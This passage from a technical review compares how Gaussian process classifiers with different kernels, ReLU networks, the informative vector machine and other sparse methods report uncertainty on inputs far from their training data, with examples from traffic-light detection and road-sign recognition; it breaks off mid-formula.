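How far is far enough? Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, answered this for radial basis function networks, whose score for each class is a weighted sum of squared-exponential bumps centred on the training inputs. The latent mean of a Gaussian process classifier with this kernel has the same form. They proved that, with K classes, every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

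r² ≥ 2ℓ² ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the weights of any two classes differ in total. With two classes and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 3.5 length-scales if A is 10 and 5.1 if A is 10,000. A thousandfold increase in the weights adds less than two length-scales. The theorem applies to a single fitted network without any averaging, which agrees with what happened to the latent mean in the one-label example.

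A squared-exponential classifier can revert to 50% even when a confident prediction would be correct. If its kernel uses one length-scale for all features, a change in any feature counts as distance, even if that feature is irrelevant to the class. Changing 100 irrelevant pixels by 0.3 each moves an image a distance of 3, which is enough to bring the prediction close to 50% if the length-scale is 1. Sometimes the trend in the data also continues far from the training points, in which case the linear classifier's confident extrapolation is correct and the squared-exponential classifier's 50% is needlessly uncertain. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, say that Gaussian processes with stationary kernels avoid overconfident extrapolation but have limited power to represent complicated functions.

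### The plateau of a linear kernel

With several features, the latent function of a linear kernel is an offset plus w · x, where w is a vector of weights. Let the posterior over w have mean m and covariance S, and move a distance t away from the origin along a unit direction u. For large t the offset stops mattering. The latent mean is then about t (m · u) and the latent standard deviation about t √(uᵀSu), so the distance cancels:

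p(class 1) → Φ(m · u / √(uᵀSu)).

Very far from the training data, only the sign of the latent function matters, so the limit is the posterior probability that the function slopes upward in the direction u.

More training data raise this plateau, which makes any overconfidence worse. Once the estimated slope has settled, its posterior standard deviation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Suppose that after 25 examples the mean slope is one standard deviation from zero, which puts the plateau at 84%. After 100 examples the mean is two standard deviations from zero and the plateau is 97.7%, and after 400 it is four and the plateau is 99.997%. The classifier becomes more confident about inputs a thousand times further away even if all the new examples lie close to the old ones.

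With the losses from the self-driving car example, the car goes whenever the probability of a clear road exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. A linear classifier whose slope towards "clear" is more than 2.06 posterior standard deviations from zero will keep the car moving for all inputs far enough in that direction, whereas a classifier with a decaying kernel and a zero prior mean will eventually stop the car as inputs get farther from the training data.

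The plateau is at 50% only where m · u = 0. This can happen by coincidence, or because the training data never varied in the direction u. Add a second feature to the one-label example, with the same prior variance of 4 for its weight, and place the training example at (1, 0). The label provides no information about the second weight. As the new input moves from (1, 0) to (1, t), the latent mean stays where it was and the variance grows:

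| Second feature, t | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.703 |
| 3 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.528 |

So a linear kernel can give cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as long as they are unfamiliar in a feature that was constant in training. If an input moves in familiar and unfamiliar directions at once, the confidence is intermediate. Suppose the slope along a familiar direction has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, while the slope along an unfamiliar one still has its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The predicted probability then levels off at practically 100% in the familiar direction but at 84% in a direction 45 degrees from it.

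### When the posterior equals the prior

Features that never vary are common. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, many pixels near the border are black in every image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies how such features affect Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks with different weights. The paper assumes that the weights and offsets in the first layer have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance. If all training inputs lie in a plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the combination of first-layer weights and offset that measures departures from the plane has the same posterior as prior. This combination does not affect any training prediction, so the labels provide no information about it.

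This looks like the linear case above, but the consequences are much worse. Izmailov and colleagues tested a 20-layer network on pixelated colour photographs. The Bayesian average classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single network with the most probable weights. On unaltered photographs, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points better than the single network.

The two models differ in how a random weight enters the prediction. A linear Gaussian process classifier multiplies noise in a border pixel by a weight whose posterior mean is zero, which raises the latent variance without changing the latent mean. The predicted class therefore stays the same and the confidence drops. In the neural networks, the product first passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A product that is equally often positive and negative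 then has a positive average. If its standard deviation is 1, for example, the average after the ReLU is 0.4. The noise therefore shifts the averaged prediction and can change the predicted class. The single most probable network sets the same weights to zero, so the noise does not affect its prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues note that Bayesian model averaging typically does not harm predictions under distribution shift for models linear in their parameters, including Gaussian process regression, because the averaged prediction is the same as that of the single most probable model.

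### Non-linear kernels that also grow

Some non-linear kernels also stay confident far from the training data. The latent functions of the quadratic kernel k(x, x′) = 4(xx′)² are parabolas centred on the origin. With one label at x = 1, this kernel gives class 1 a probability of 0.848 at x = 2 and 0.852 at x = 4, so it reaches the linear kernel's plateau sooner. It also gives 0.852 at x = −10, because the parabolas are symmetric. For a polynomial kernel of any degree, the highest power dominates far from the data. The latent mean and standard deviation then grow at the same rate in almost every direction, so their ratio approaches a constant.

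ReLU networks lead to another such kernel. A network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer gets infinitely wide. Meronen and colleagues give its kernel as the average, over the random weights, of the product of a hidden unit's outputs at the two inputs. For ReLU units, this is the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul introduced in 2009. With a single input feature and no offsets, two inputs on the same side of zero activate the same units, so their covariance is proportional to xx′, while inputs on opposite sides share no active units and have zero covariance. When the kernel is scaled to match the earlier example, the classifier gives exactly the linear kernel's probabilities for positive x and 50% for negative x. With more features, the covariance depends on the angle between the inputs but still grows in proportion to their lengths,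 so confidence levels off along every ray from the origin.

Kernels thus fall into groups according to how fast the latent mean and standard deviation grow with distance. The table gives these growth rates at a large distance t in a typical direction, with the one-label probability at x = 10 for comparison.

| Kernel | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Probability at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
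| Squared-exponential | goes to 0 | goes to σ | 0.500 |
| Linear | grows as t | grows as t | 0.852 |
| Quadratic | grows as t² | grows as t² | 0.852 |
| Arc-cosine (ReLU) | grows as t | grows as t | 0.852 |
| Cubic spline | grows as t | grows as t^1.5 | 0.634 |

Confidence can still return to 50% with a growing kernel such as the cubic spline, because its latent standard deviation grows faster than its latent mean. The return is slow. The one-label probability is 0.784 at x = 2 and is still 0.543 at x = 100, whereas with the squared-exponential kernel it drops below 0.543 within two length-scales.

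### From ReLU networks to the cubic spline

Interest in this kernel came from a problem with ordinary neural networks. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. If you keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one piece that extends to infinity, where the score of each class changes linearly. Hein and colleagues used this to prove that, for almost any input, the confidence in some class tends to 100% as the scale increases. Their proof assumes that no piece has two classes whose scores change in exactly the same way, a condition they consider very mild for a trained network. In Gaussian process terms, a single network has something like a growing latent mean, but no latent variance to reduce its confidence.

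They concluded that no rescaling of the scores could detect these inputs, and that an option to reject uncertain inputs would not help. An extra class can help if its score grows fast enough. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) constructs an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data, without averaging over weights.

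The averaging approach came earlier. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over a two-class network's weights and proved that confidence far from the data then has a limit that can stay below 100%. Treating only the last layer this way is enough. The network's earlier layers then act as a fixed set of features, and the last layer is a Bayesian linear classifier on them. The proof uses the logistic function and a close approximation to its average, and bounds the limit by

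s(‖μ‖ / √(π λ/8)),

where s is the logistic function, μ is the mean of the last-layer weights, and λ is their posterior variance in the direction where it is smallest.

"Fixes" overstates this result. If ‖μ‖ = 5, the bound is 83% when λ = 25 but 99.97% when λ = 1, where λ is the variance in the direction the data constrain most. Raising the prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, as Kristiadi and colleagues show, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

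In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) trace the plateau to the finite number of ReLU units, which limits the latent variance to growing with the square of the distance. If new units keep switching on at ever greater distances, the variance grows with the cube of the distance. In the limit of infinitely many evenly spaced units, the kernel becomes the cubic spline kernel.

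Their method adds a Gaussian process with a two-sided version of this kernel to an already trained network. The process's variance is close to zero near the origin, where they assume the data lie after centring and scaling, so predictions for familiar inputs hardly change. Far from the origin, this variance dominates, and they prove that every class probability tends to 1/C for C classes if one treats the network as linear in its weights and uses an approximate formula for the averaged probabilities. In their tests on scaled-up digit images, the confidence of the Bayesian neural network alone stayed well above the ideal 10%, while that of the extended network reached 10% at a fairly small scaling factor.

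A guarantee about infinitely distant inputs may be of little help in predicting how a system handles the unfamiliar inputs it meets in practice. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no image can be infinitely far away, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Kristiadi and colleagues found that their kernel's variance grew slowly around the data, so they applied it to the network's internal features as well. They then measured a detector's false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, averaged over five unfamiliar image sets. For the network trained on digits, the rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9%, but for the one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the method on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar images somewhat worse.

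Bounding the input range helps linear kernels even less. In the one-label example, the linear classifier's predicted probability has risen more than two thirds of the way to its plateau by x = 2.

### Returning to 50% with no variance left

Predictive probability can return to 50% while the other measures of uncertainty go wrong. Meronen and colleagues designed the activation functions in their 2020 paper to imitate the Matérn family, a widely used group of stationary kernels that includes the squared-exponential as its smoothest member. With Gaussian offsets, however, a hidden layer places most of its non-linear behaviour near the origin. The resulting kernel is the stationary one multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope at each input,

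exp(−|x|² / 2s²) × k(x, x′) × exp(−|x′|² / 2s²),

where s sets the width of the envelope. They call such a kernel locally stationary.

Far from the origin, the latent mean and variance go to zero. With s² = 3 and a prior variance of 4 at the origin, the prior variance falls to 0.2 at x = 3 and 0.001 at x = 5. The predictive probability at x = 5 is close to 50%, so its normalised entropy is close to 1. But the class-probability spread there is at most about 0.012, compared with 0.38 for a stationary kernel with the same signal variance. In the Beta example, the spread fell to 0.016 only after a thousand observations. A system that uses the spread to detect missing data would therefore treat x = 5 as a point with ample evidence of an even split.

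With a linear kernel, by contrast, the latent variance grows without limit, reaching 196 at x = 10 in the one-label example, while the predictive probability hardly changes.

In 2021 Meronen and colleagues removed the envelope by using periodic activation functions. If a hidden unit computes √2 sin(wx + b) and the offset b is uniform over a full period, averaging the product of the unit's outputs at x and x′ over b gives cos(w(x − x′)), which is stationary. The distribution of w then determines the kernel. Gaussian weights give the squared-exponential kernel, and weights from the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution give other members of the Matérn family.

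This holds exactly only for infinitely many units. A sum of K random cosines keeps fluctuating around zero as distance grows, with a typical size of 1/√(2K), or 0.13 for 30 units, so a finite network reverts only approximately. On rotated digits, Meronen and colleagues found that networks with ReLU, locally stationary and periodic activations were about equally accurate, but only the ReLU network was overconfident. They also report that the periodic networks were harder to fit and needed relatively many hidden units with the usual approximations.

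### Why regression is different

Much of the intuition about how Gaussian processes handle unfamiliar inputs comes from regression. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, write that Gaussian process regression can report high uncertainty on inputs outside the training distribution. They add that engineers who use it to replace computationally demanding simulations make little effort to check the quality of that uncertainty, probably because their predictions stay within fixed design limits. Grimmett and colleagues also note that variance in regression grows away from the data, and they attribute this to the same averaging that moderates a classifier's predictions.

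The comparison between kernels turns around when one moves from regression to classification. Suppose the true function is y = x, the training inputs lie between 0 and 3, and the kernel is squared-exponential with a signal variance of 4. At x = 100 the prediction has returned to 0, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 4 for the function's value. The true value is 100, which is 50 standard deviations away. The latent variance stops growing at σ², but the error continues to grow with the distance. Under a linear kernel the error bar widens in proportion to x, so it keeps pace with any error in the estimated slope. (It would fall behind if the true function were a parabola.)

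In regression, then, the squared-exponential kernel can be the badly overconfident one far from the training data. Its return to the prior assumes a particular scale for the function, which the true function may exceed. In classification, the same return gives a probability of 50%, which loses 0.69 on the logarithmic score whichever class is correct and however far away the input is. A linear classifier whose predicted probability levels off at 99.9% loses 6.9 each time it is wrong, and that loss can grow without limit as training data accumulate.

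## What does the informative vector machine change?

The full Gaussian process classifier becomes impractical with more than a few thousand training examples. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, n, and its memory use grows with the square because it stores the n × n matrix K. For 59,000 handwritten digits, K has 3.5 billion entries and takes up about 28 gigabytes.

The informative vector machine (IVM) computes its posterior from a chosen subset of the training points, called the active set. The support vector machine also ends up relying on a fraction of its training points. In *Fast Sparse Gaussian Process Methods*, Lawrence, Seeger and Herbrich (2003) wanted a classifier that matched the support vector machine's speed and accuracy but also gave probabilities that account for the latent variance.

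### The algorithm

The IVM builds on assumed density filtering, the single-pass version of expectation propagation, but it stops the pass early and chooses the order in which the labels come in:

1. Start with an empty active set. The latent mean at every training input is 0, and the latent variance is its prior value.
2. Give each point outside the active set a score, which is the reduction in the entropy of the posterior that adding the point would bring.
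3. Add the point with the highest score, and replace its S-shaped curve with the Gaussian factor that gives the correct mean and variance for its latent value.
4. Update the latent mean and variance at all the training inputs.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the active set has d points, a number fixed in advance.

Under a stationary kernel all points have the same score at the start, so the first choice is random.

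Each score takes a fixed number of operations, because it depends only on the point's label and its current latent mean and variance. Adding a point takes time proportional to n × d, so the whole run takes time proportional to n × d². It uses memory proportional to n × d. With 59,000 digits and 2,740 active points, n × d² is about 460 times smaller than n³, and the largest matrix takes 1.3 gigabytes instead of 28. Predicting the latent mean at a new input takes time proportional to d, and predicting the variance takes time proportional to d².

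Lawrence and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, each distinguishing one digit from the other nine. For a fair comparison, they set d to roughly the number of points a support vector machine had used, between 820 and 2,740. The IVM's error rates ranged from 0.18% to 0.55% and the support vector machine's from 0.20% to 0.58%, and the IVM took about 50% to 70% as long to train. On the hardest task, recognising nines, they also let both classifiers reject the test images they were least sure of. At equal rejection rates, the IVM made fewer errors on the remaining images. So even with less than 5% of the training points, the IVM's probabilities predicted its mistakes better than distance from the boundary predicted the support vector machine's.

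In those experiments, a separate validation set determined the kernel's settings. Lawrence, Seeger and Herbrich (2005), in *The Informative Vector Machine*, instead chose them by alternating two steps. The first step selects an active set under the current kernel. The second holds that set and its Gaussian factors fixed while an optimiser adjusts the kernel to maximise an approximate marginal likelihood. Four or five rounds were enough in their experiments, although the procedure is not guaranteed to converge. On a set of 7,291 postal digits, with 500 active points and no validation set, the ten-class error was 4.58%, in line with other methods.

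This marginal likelihood covers only the labels in the active set, which is not a random sample. In one synthetic test, the data came from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 0.32 and a signal variance of 100. The IVM estimated the length-scale at 0.34 but the signal variance at only 6.5. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the squashing function, which removes much of the information about the variance, and the full classifier has the same difficulty. With this estimate, the latent variance far from the data would be 6.5 instead of 100.

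### Which points score highly

The entropy of a Gaussian measures how spread out it is. For one variable it is half the logarithm of the variance, plus a constant. Adding a training point changes what we know about its own latent value, and about the others only through that one, so the reduction in the entropy of the whole posterior equals the reduction for that single latent value:

score = ½ ln(old variance / new variance).

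For the probit, the new variance has a closed form. Let the point have label y (+1 or −1), latent mean μ and latent variance v. Write z = yμ/√(1 + v), and let r be the standard normal density at z divided by Φ(z). Adding the point removes a fraction

v/(1 + v) × r(r + z)

of its latent variance. The table applies this to three candidates that all have a latent variance of 4. The scores are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

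| Latent mean before | Label | Score | Variance after | Latent mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | class 1 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 1.43 |
| 3 | class 1 | 0.12 | 3.13 | 3.32 |
| 3 | other class | 0.55 | 1.32 | −0.23 |

The classifier gives both labels equal probability for the first candidate, so either label would be equally useful. It already gives the second candidate's label a probability of 91%, so confirming it adds little. The third candidate has the same input as the second but the opposite label, and its score is more than four times as high. Most methods for choosing which examples to label must use an expected score because the label isn't available yet. The IVM selects from examples that are already labelled, so it can use the actual label in the score and pick examples with surprising labels first.

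A label can be surprising because the class boundary is more complicated than the model had assumed. It can also be surprising because somebody made a mistake. The score is the same in both cases. Suppose 2% of 10,000 training labels are wrong and the active set holds 500 points. If the algorithm picked every wrong label, they would make up 40% of the active set. Lawrence and colleagues did not run an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, so this worst case follows from the formula and nobody should read it as a measured effect. (Support vector machines have a similar habit, since they keep the training points they misclassify.)

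Two things limit the damage. First, a wrong label raises the scores of correctly labelled points near it. After the third candidate joins the active set, the probability of class 1 at that input drops from 91% to 44%. A correctly labelled point at almost the same input now scores 0.24, up from 0.12, so it is more likely to join. But adding it raises the probability only to 66% and uses another place in the set.

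Second, the score of a point with latent variance v cannot exceed ½ ln(1 + v), however surprising its label. With a signal variance of 4, a point in an unexplored region scores 0.36. Once nearby active points have reduced the latent variance at a mislabelled point to 1, that point can score at most 0.35. The algorithm therefore tends to explore new regions before it selects points with contradictory labels in regions it has already explored.

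A modeller who expects labelling errors can also add a white-noise term to the kernel, which adds independent variance at each training point. Lawrence and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to using a shallower squashing function. If the noise variance in the example rises from 1 to 10, the three scores become 0.10, 0.07 and 0.13. Their order is the same, but the wrong label's score is now only slightly higher than the others.

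### What happens to the uncertainty

At a new input x*, the IVM's latent variance is

v* = k(x*, x*) − kᵀ(K + D)⁻¹k,

where k and K now hold the prior covariances for the active points only, and D is a diagonal matrix with the variances of their Gaussian factors. The first term is the full prior variance at x*. Far from its active set, the IVM therefore behaves as the full classifier does far from its training data, reverting to the prior with a decaying kernel and levelling off with a linear one.

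The points left out do not appear in the formula. With ten training examples of label 1 at practically the same input, and again a signal variance of 4, the full classifier gives class 1 a probability of 97% there, with a normalised entropy of 0.20. An IVM that has kept only one of the ten gives 80%, with an entropy of 0.73. This is quite likely to happen when the IVM can keep only a few points, because once it has included the first of the ten, the second scores 0.16, while any point in an unexplored region scores 0.36.

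A sparse classifier of this kind should therefore be underconfident on familiar inputs, and get more confident as the active set grows. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues observed this in 2013 with a traffic light detector, in *Driven Learning for Driving*. They trained IVMs on 550 image windows, with active sets containing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them, and tested each IVM on 11,000 windows. Confidence increased with the size of the active set, but very little beyond 60%, where the IVM already behaved like the full classifier. At 20%, about 6,000 correct predictions and fewer than ten incorrect ones had a normalised entropy below 0.5 (a probability above 89%).

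Adding examples to the active set can also make the classifier more confident in wrong predictions. This happens when the added examples are near a misclassified input and mostly belong to the wrong class.

In the extreme case, the active set has no points in a region that the training data covered, so the region looks unexplored. Anyone running the algorithm can check for this. If it compares all the candidates at every step, each point left out scored no higher than the last one added. With a signal variance of 4, a point that still has its prior mean and variance scores 0.36, so a final score of 0.10 means that no such point remains. A final score near 0.36 means that the active set is too small to cover the data. The check is weaker for the faster version that Lawrence and colleagues used on the digits, which compared only 500 candidates at a time after the first 200 points.

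### Other ways to be sparse

Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) compared the main alternatives for regression in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*. They included using just a subset of the data, but only as a baseline, because they doubted that a method that ignores part of the data can represent uncertainty realistically. Their illustration used a random subset, and they allowed that a better selection might help. An IVM is in effect the same method with a carefully selected subset.

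The other methods in the comparison use all n training points, but training and test values of the function can influence each other only through the function's values at m inducing points. Their computing time is proportional to n × m², the same order as for the IVM, so they don't have to discard training points to save time.

These methods differ in how they treat the variance that the inducing points leave unexplained. The oldest, the subset of regressors, leaves it out. Its functions are weighted sums of m kernel bumps centred on the inducing inputs, so every function the model can represent is close to zero where all the bumps are close to zero. A later method, the deterministic training conditional, gives the same mean but restores the missing variance at the test input, so the variance returns to its prior value far from the inducing points. Two more refined versions also include some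 or all of the missing variance at the training inputs.

A small regression example shows how the errors differ. Suppose we take ten measurements at a single input, each with noise variance 1, and use a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance 4 and one inducing point at that input. The table gives the posterior variance of the function.

| Distance in length-scales | Full Gaussian process | One measurement kept | Subset of regressors |
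|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 3.94 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00001 |

The deterministic training conditional matches the full process exactly here, because all the data are at the inducing point. Keeping only one measurement makes the variance eight times too large at the data but leaves it almost correct further away. The subset of regressors gives the exact variance at the data, but almost none three length-scales away. For a system that has to recognise unfamiliar inputs, underestimating the variance far from the data is much worse than overestimating it at the data.

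The relevance vector machine, introduced in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001), makes the same error. It starts with one basis function per training point, usually a squared-exponential bump, and gives each bump's weight its own prior variance. Maximising the marginal likelihood drives most of these variances to zero, which removes the corresponding bumps. *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) showed that the model's error bars are widest near the remaining bumps and shrink to the noise level far away. Replacing the bumps with functions that grow with distance did not solve the problem, because a sum of M functions has only M adjustable weights and the data soon determine them all.

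Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's remedy is to add one more basis function at prediction time, centred on the test input. On Boston house prices, where about 27 of 455 basis functions were kept, this lowered the average negative log score from 0.469 to 0.408. A full Gaussian process scored 0.219, so most of the loss came from the sparsity. The remedy also needs all the training data for every prediction, which defeats the purpose of a sparse method, and they offer it mainly to support their diagnosis. They rejected refitting with only the labels of the points that were kept, because the variance would be too large wherever other training data had been dropped, a weakness the IVM shares.

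The shrinking variance is harder to notice in classification. If the bumps vanish far from the data, the predicted probability still returns to 50% there, and only the spread of the class probability is misleadingly small, as with the locally stationary kernels.

### Choosing what a human should label

Triebel and colleagues built the traffic-light detector to test whether better uncertainty estimates save human effort. Self-driving cars often rely on maps that mark every traffic light, and people make these maps by hand. In active learning, the classifier labels what it can, a person labels the examples with the least certain predictions, and the classifier trains again with those added. The person's time is well spent only if the uncertain examples are also informative.

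Triebel and colleagues compared an IVM with a support vector machine on 11,179 video frames from a car driving through central Paris. Each image window had 200 features. The IVM's active set was 20% of its training data, and they converted the support vector machine's scores to probabilities. Both classifiers used a squared-exponential kernel.

Triebel and colleagues ran a crossover experiment to separate how well each classifier chose examples from how well it learned from them. An IVM and a support vector machine trained on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background windows and then classified 1,000 new windows. Each chose at most 50 of these to be labelled, all with a normalised entropy above 0.97, which means a probability between about 40% and 60%. The researchers then trained a new IVM and a new support vector machine on each of the two enlarged training sets. Over 100 repetitions,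 both kinds of classifier had higher precision and recall with the examples that the IVM had chosen. The differences were significant at the 95% level but small, because precision and recall were already above roughly 95%.

A second experiment measured learning over eleven rounds using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. It started with 50 traffic lights and 500 background windows, and each round brought 1,000 new windows and up to 50 new labels. The IVM began behind the support vector machine, overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead. Both classifiers learned faster from examples they were uncertain about than from random ones. At the start, the IVM's most confident predictions were nearly all of plain surfaces such as tarmac, and its least confident ones were all of traffic lights. A few rounds later, it recognised similar traffic lights with high confidence.

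Training took about 1.5 seconds for the IVM and 10 minutes for the support vector machine. Most of that gap comes from choosing the kernel's settings. The support vector machine needed a search over 144 combinations with ten fits each, and each fit took well under a second. The IVM got its settings from the marginal likelihood instead.

These results cover one city, one type of object and one rival classifier, and every test window belonged to a class in the training data. They support the claim that the IVM's uncertainty is useful near the class boundary. Later tests used unseen road signs to check whether uncertainty also rises for new kinds of object. Robotics researchers have also moved on to other classifiers. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Feng, Durner, Triebel and colleagues pursued the same aim with neural networks.

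### Forgetting

A robot that keeps adding labelled examples will eventually run out of memory. To prevent this, Triebel and colleagues rank all the training points after each round by their entropy score from the last selection, and delete the lowest-scoring ones until 550 remain. They describe this as forgetting stale data, but the ranking does not use the age of an example. In the traffic-light experiment, the detector had the same F1 with this cap as without it. This was a mild test, because the uncapped training set grew only to about 650 examples, and they expect the result to depend on the data set.

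They also point out that the ranking wrongly treats the examples as independent. Two near-identical examples can both have low scores because each makes the other redundant. Deleting one is harmless, but deleting both makes the latent variance around them rise again. This failure is fairly safe for a robot that can ask for help, because it will be uncertain about the next such input and can request a new label.

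Wrong labels from the human are a bigger worry. When the classifier is undecided, either label gets the same score, so a mistake does not stand out at first. Once later examples make the classifier confident about similar inputs, the wrong label becomes surprising and its score rises. It would then be among the last examples deleted, after the correct labels that contradict it, which have lower scores.

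## Are these classifiers uncertain about objects they were never trained on?

Grimmett and colleagues, a robotics group at the University of Oxford, tested this with German road signs. They published a first version in 2013 and a larger one in a journal in 2016. They trained classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, then gave them photographs of other signs, such as "keep left". Both answers are wrong for such a sign, so a good classifier should give each a probability close to 50%.

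### Averaging, and the rivals that do without it

Grimmett and colleagues expected that classifiers that average over plausible models would be less confident about the unfamiliar signs than classifiers that keep a single best model.

They compared three Gaussian process classifiers with four other classifiers. Two of the three used the full method, one with a linear kernel and the other with a squared-exponential kernel. The third was the informative vector machine (IVM), to which Triebel and colleagues had extended the idea in 2013, with an active set of 40% of the training data. The other four, which get their probabilities in quite different ways, were support vector machines with the same two kernels, LogitBoost and a random forest.

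A support vector machine finds the surface that separates the classes with the widest margin. Its score f(x) is positive on one side of that surface and negative on the other. Platt scaling turns the score into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve,

p(class 1 at x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B)),

to the scores and labels of examples held back from training. If the fit gives A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 1 becomes 88% and a score of 3 becomes 99.8%. Two inputs with the same score always get the same probability, even if one of them is unlike anything in the training data. The fit also has little to go on when the classes are perfectly separable, because the held-out scores then contain no overlap from which to learn how steep the curve should be.

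LogitBoost builds a sequence of small decision trees, here 500, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. The final sum is a function f, which the same S-shaped curve turns into a probability. But A is fixed at −2 and B at 0, so the classifier's confidence is not corrected using held-out data. Once the trees separate the training classes, increasing the size of f further makes the training labels more probable, so the probabilities drift towards 0 and 1.

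A random forest also has 500 decision trees, but each one learns separately from a random sample of the examples and features. The forest's probability for a class is the share of trees that vote for it, so every tree has equal weight, whereas a Gaussian process classifier averages over models weighted by their plausibility. If averaging is what matters, the forest should behave more like the Gaussian process classifiers than like LogitBoost, even though LogitBoost is also built from decision trees.

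### Five unseen signs

The signs came from a public collection of more than 50,000 loosely cropped photographs. Each photograph was converted to a list of 200 numbers, each measuring how well a small image patch matched the photograph at a certain place. The classifiers were trained on 200 photographs of each of two signs. On 400 more photographs of those signs, none of the seven classifiers made a mistake, so precision and recall could not distinguish them.

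Grimmett and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 200 photographs of each of five unseen signs: roadworks, keep left, a 70 km/h speed limit, yield and right ahead. They repeated the whole procedure 40 times, each time with new patches and a new sample of photographs. The table gives the mean normalised entropy, which ranges from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided).

| Classifier | Speed limit | Lowest of the other four signs | Highest of the other four signs | Average of all five |
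|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVM | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process, linear | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine, squared-exponential | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| LogitBoost | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

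The classifiers that average over many models are more uncertain than those that use a single model. The clearest indication that averaging contributes is the contrast between LogitBoost and the forest, which are both collections of trees. On unseen signs, LogitBoost had a mean entropy of 0.02, which corresponds to 99.8% confidence in a wrong answer, while the forest had 0.69. The forest also shows that a classifier can be uncertain here without a Gaussian process or a kernel.

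These are only relative successes, because the classifiers still gave a high probability to a wrong class. An entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a probability of 80% for the favoured class, and the IVM's entropy of 0.54 for the speed-limit sign means that it assigned a probability of 88% to the sign being a lorry ban. Grimmett and colleagues attributed this low entropy to the similarity of the two signs, which are both round with a red border. They conceded that a new class is not guaranteed to lie far from the training data under the kernel, and questioned whether distance under a kernel is a sensible basis for uncertainty.

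Uncertainty also varied considerably between runs. The paper reports this variation as standard errors, but the values must be standard deviations, because a standard error of 0.24 over 40 runs, the largest reported, would imply a standard deviation of 1.5, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1. On one sign, the linear support vector machine had an average uncertainty of 0.66 and the linear Gaussian process classifier 0.78, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.11. If the runs were independent, the support vector machine would be more uncertain in about a quarter of them. The difference in the averages is therefore real, but someone who trains each classifier once may not see it.

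Averages also don't show how many unseen signs a given threshold would catch or how many familiar signs it would flag by mistake, which are the rates an engineer would most like to know. Grimmett and colleagues did not calculate them, but the histograms in the paper suggest that a threshold would work reasonably well, because all the classifiers were confident about the two trained signs.

### Why the linear kernel did as well as the squared-exponential one

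In the journal version, the linear classifier was not more confident about unseen signs than the squared-exponential one, although the linear kernel's plateau far from the training data would lead one to expect it. The two differed by no more than about 0.03 on any sign.

The most likely explanation is that the unseen signs were not far from the training data. A classifier with a squared-exponential kernel and a zero prior mean gives every distant input an entropy of 1, and the entropy on most of these signs was well below that. Large distances are also unlikely because each of the 200 features is a correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1.

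At short range the two kernels can be almost the same. The squared-exponential kernel factorises as

σ² exp(−x²/2ℓ²) exp(−x′²/2ℓ²) exp(xx′/ℓ²).

For inputs much smaller than the length-scale, the first two exponentials are close to 1 and the last is close to 1 + xx′/ℓ². The kernel is then approximately the linear kernel σ² + (σ²/ℓ²) xx′.

An example with two training labels shows how long the resemblance lasts. Put class 1 at x = 1 and the other class at x = −1, and use the probit squashing function. The exact probability of class 1 at a new input is then

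1/2 + (arcsin ρ₁ − arcsin ρ₂) / (π − 2 arcsin ρ₁₂),

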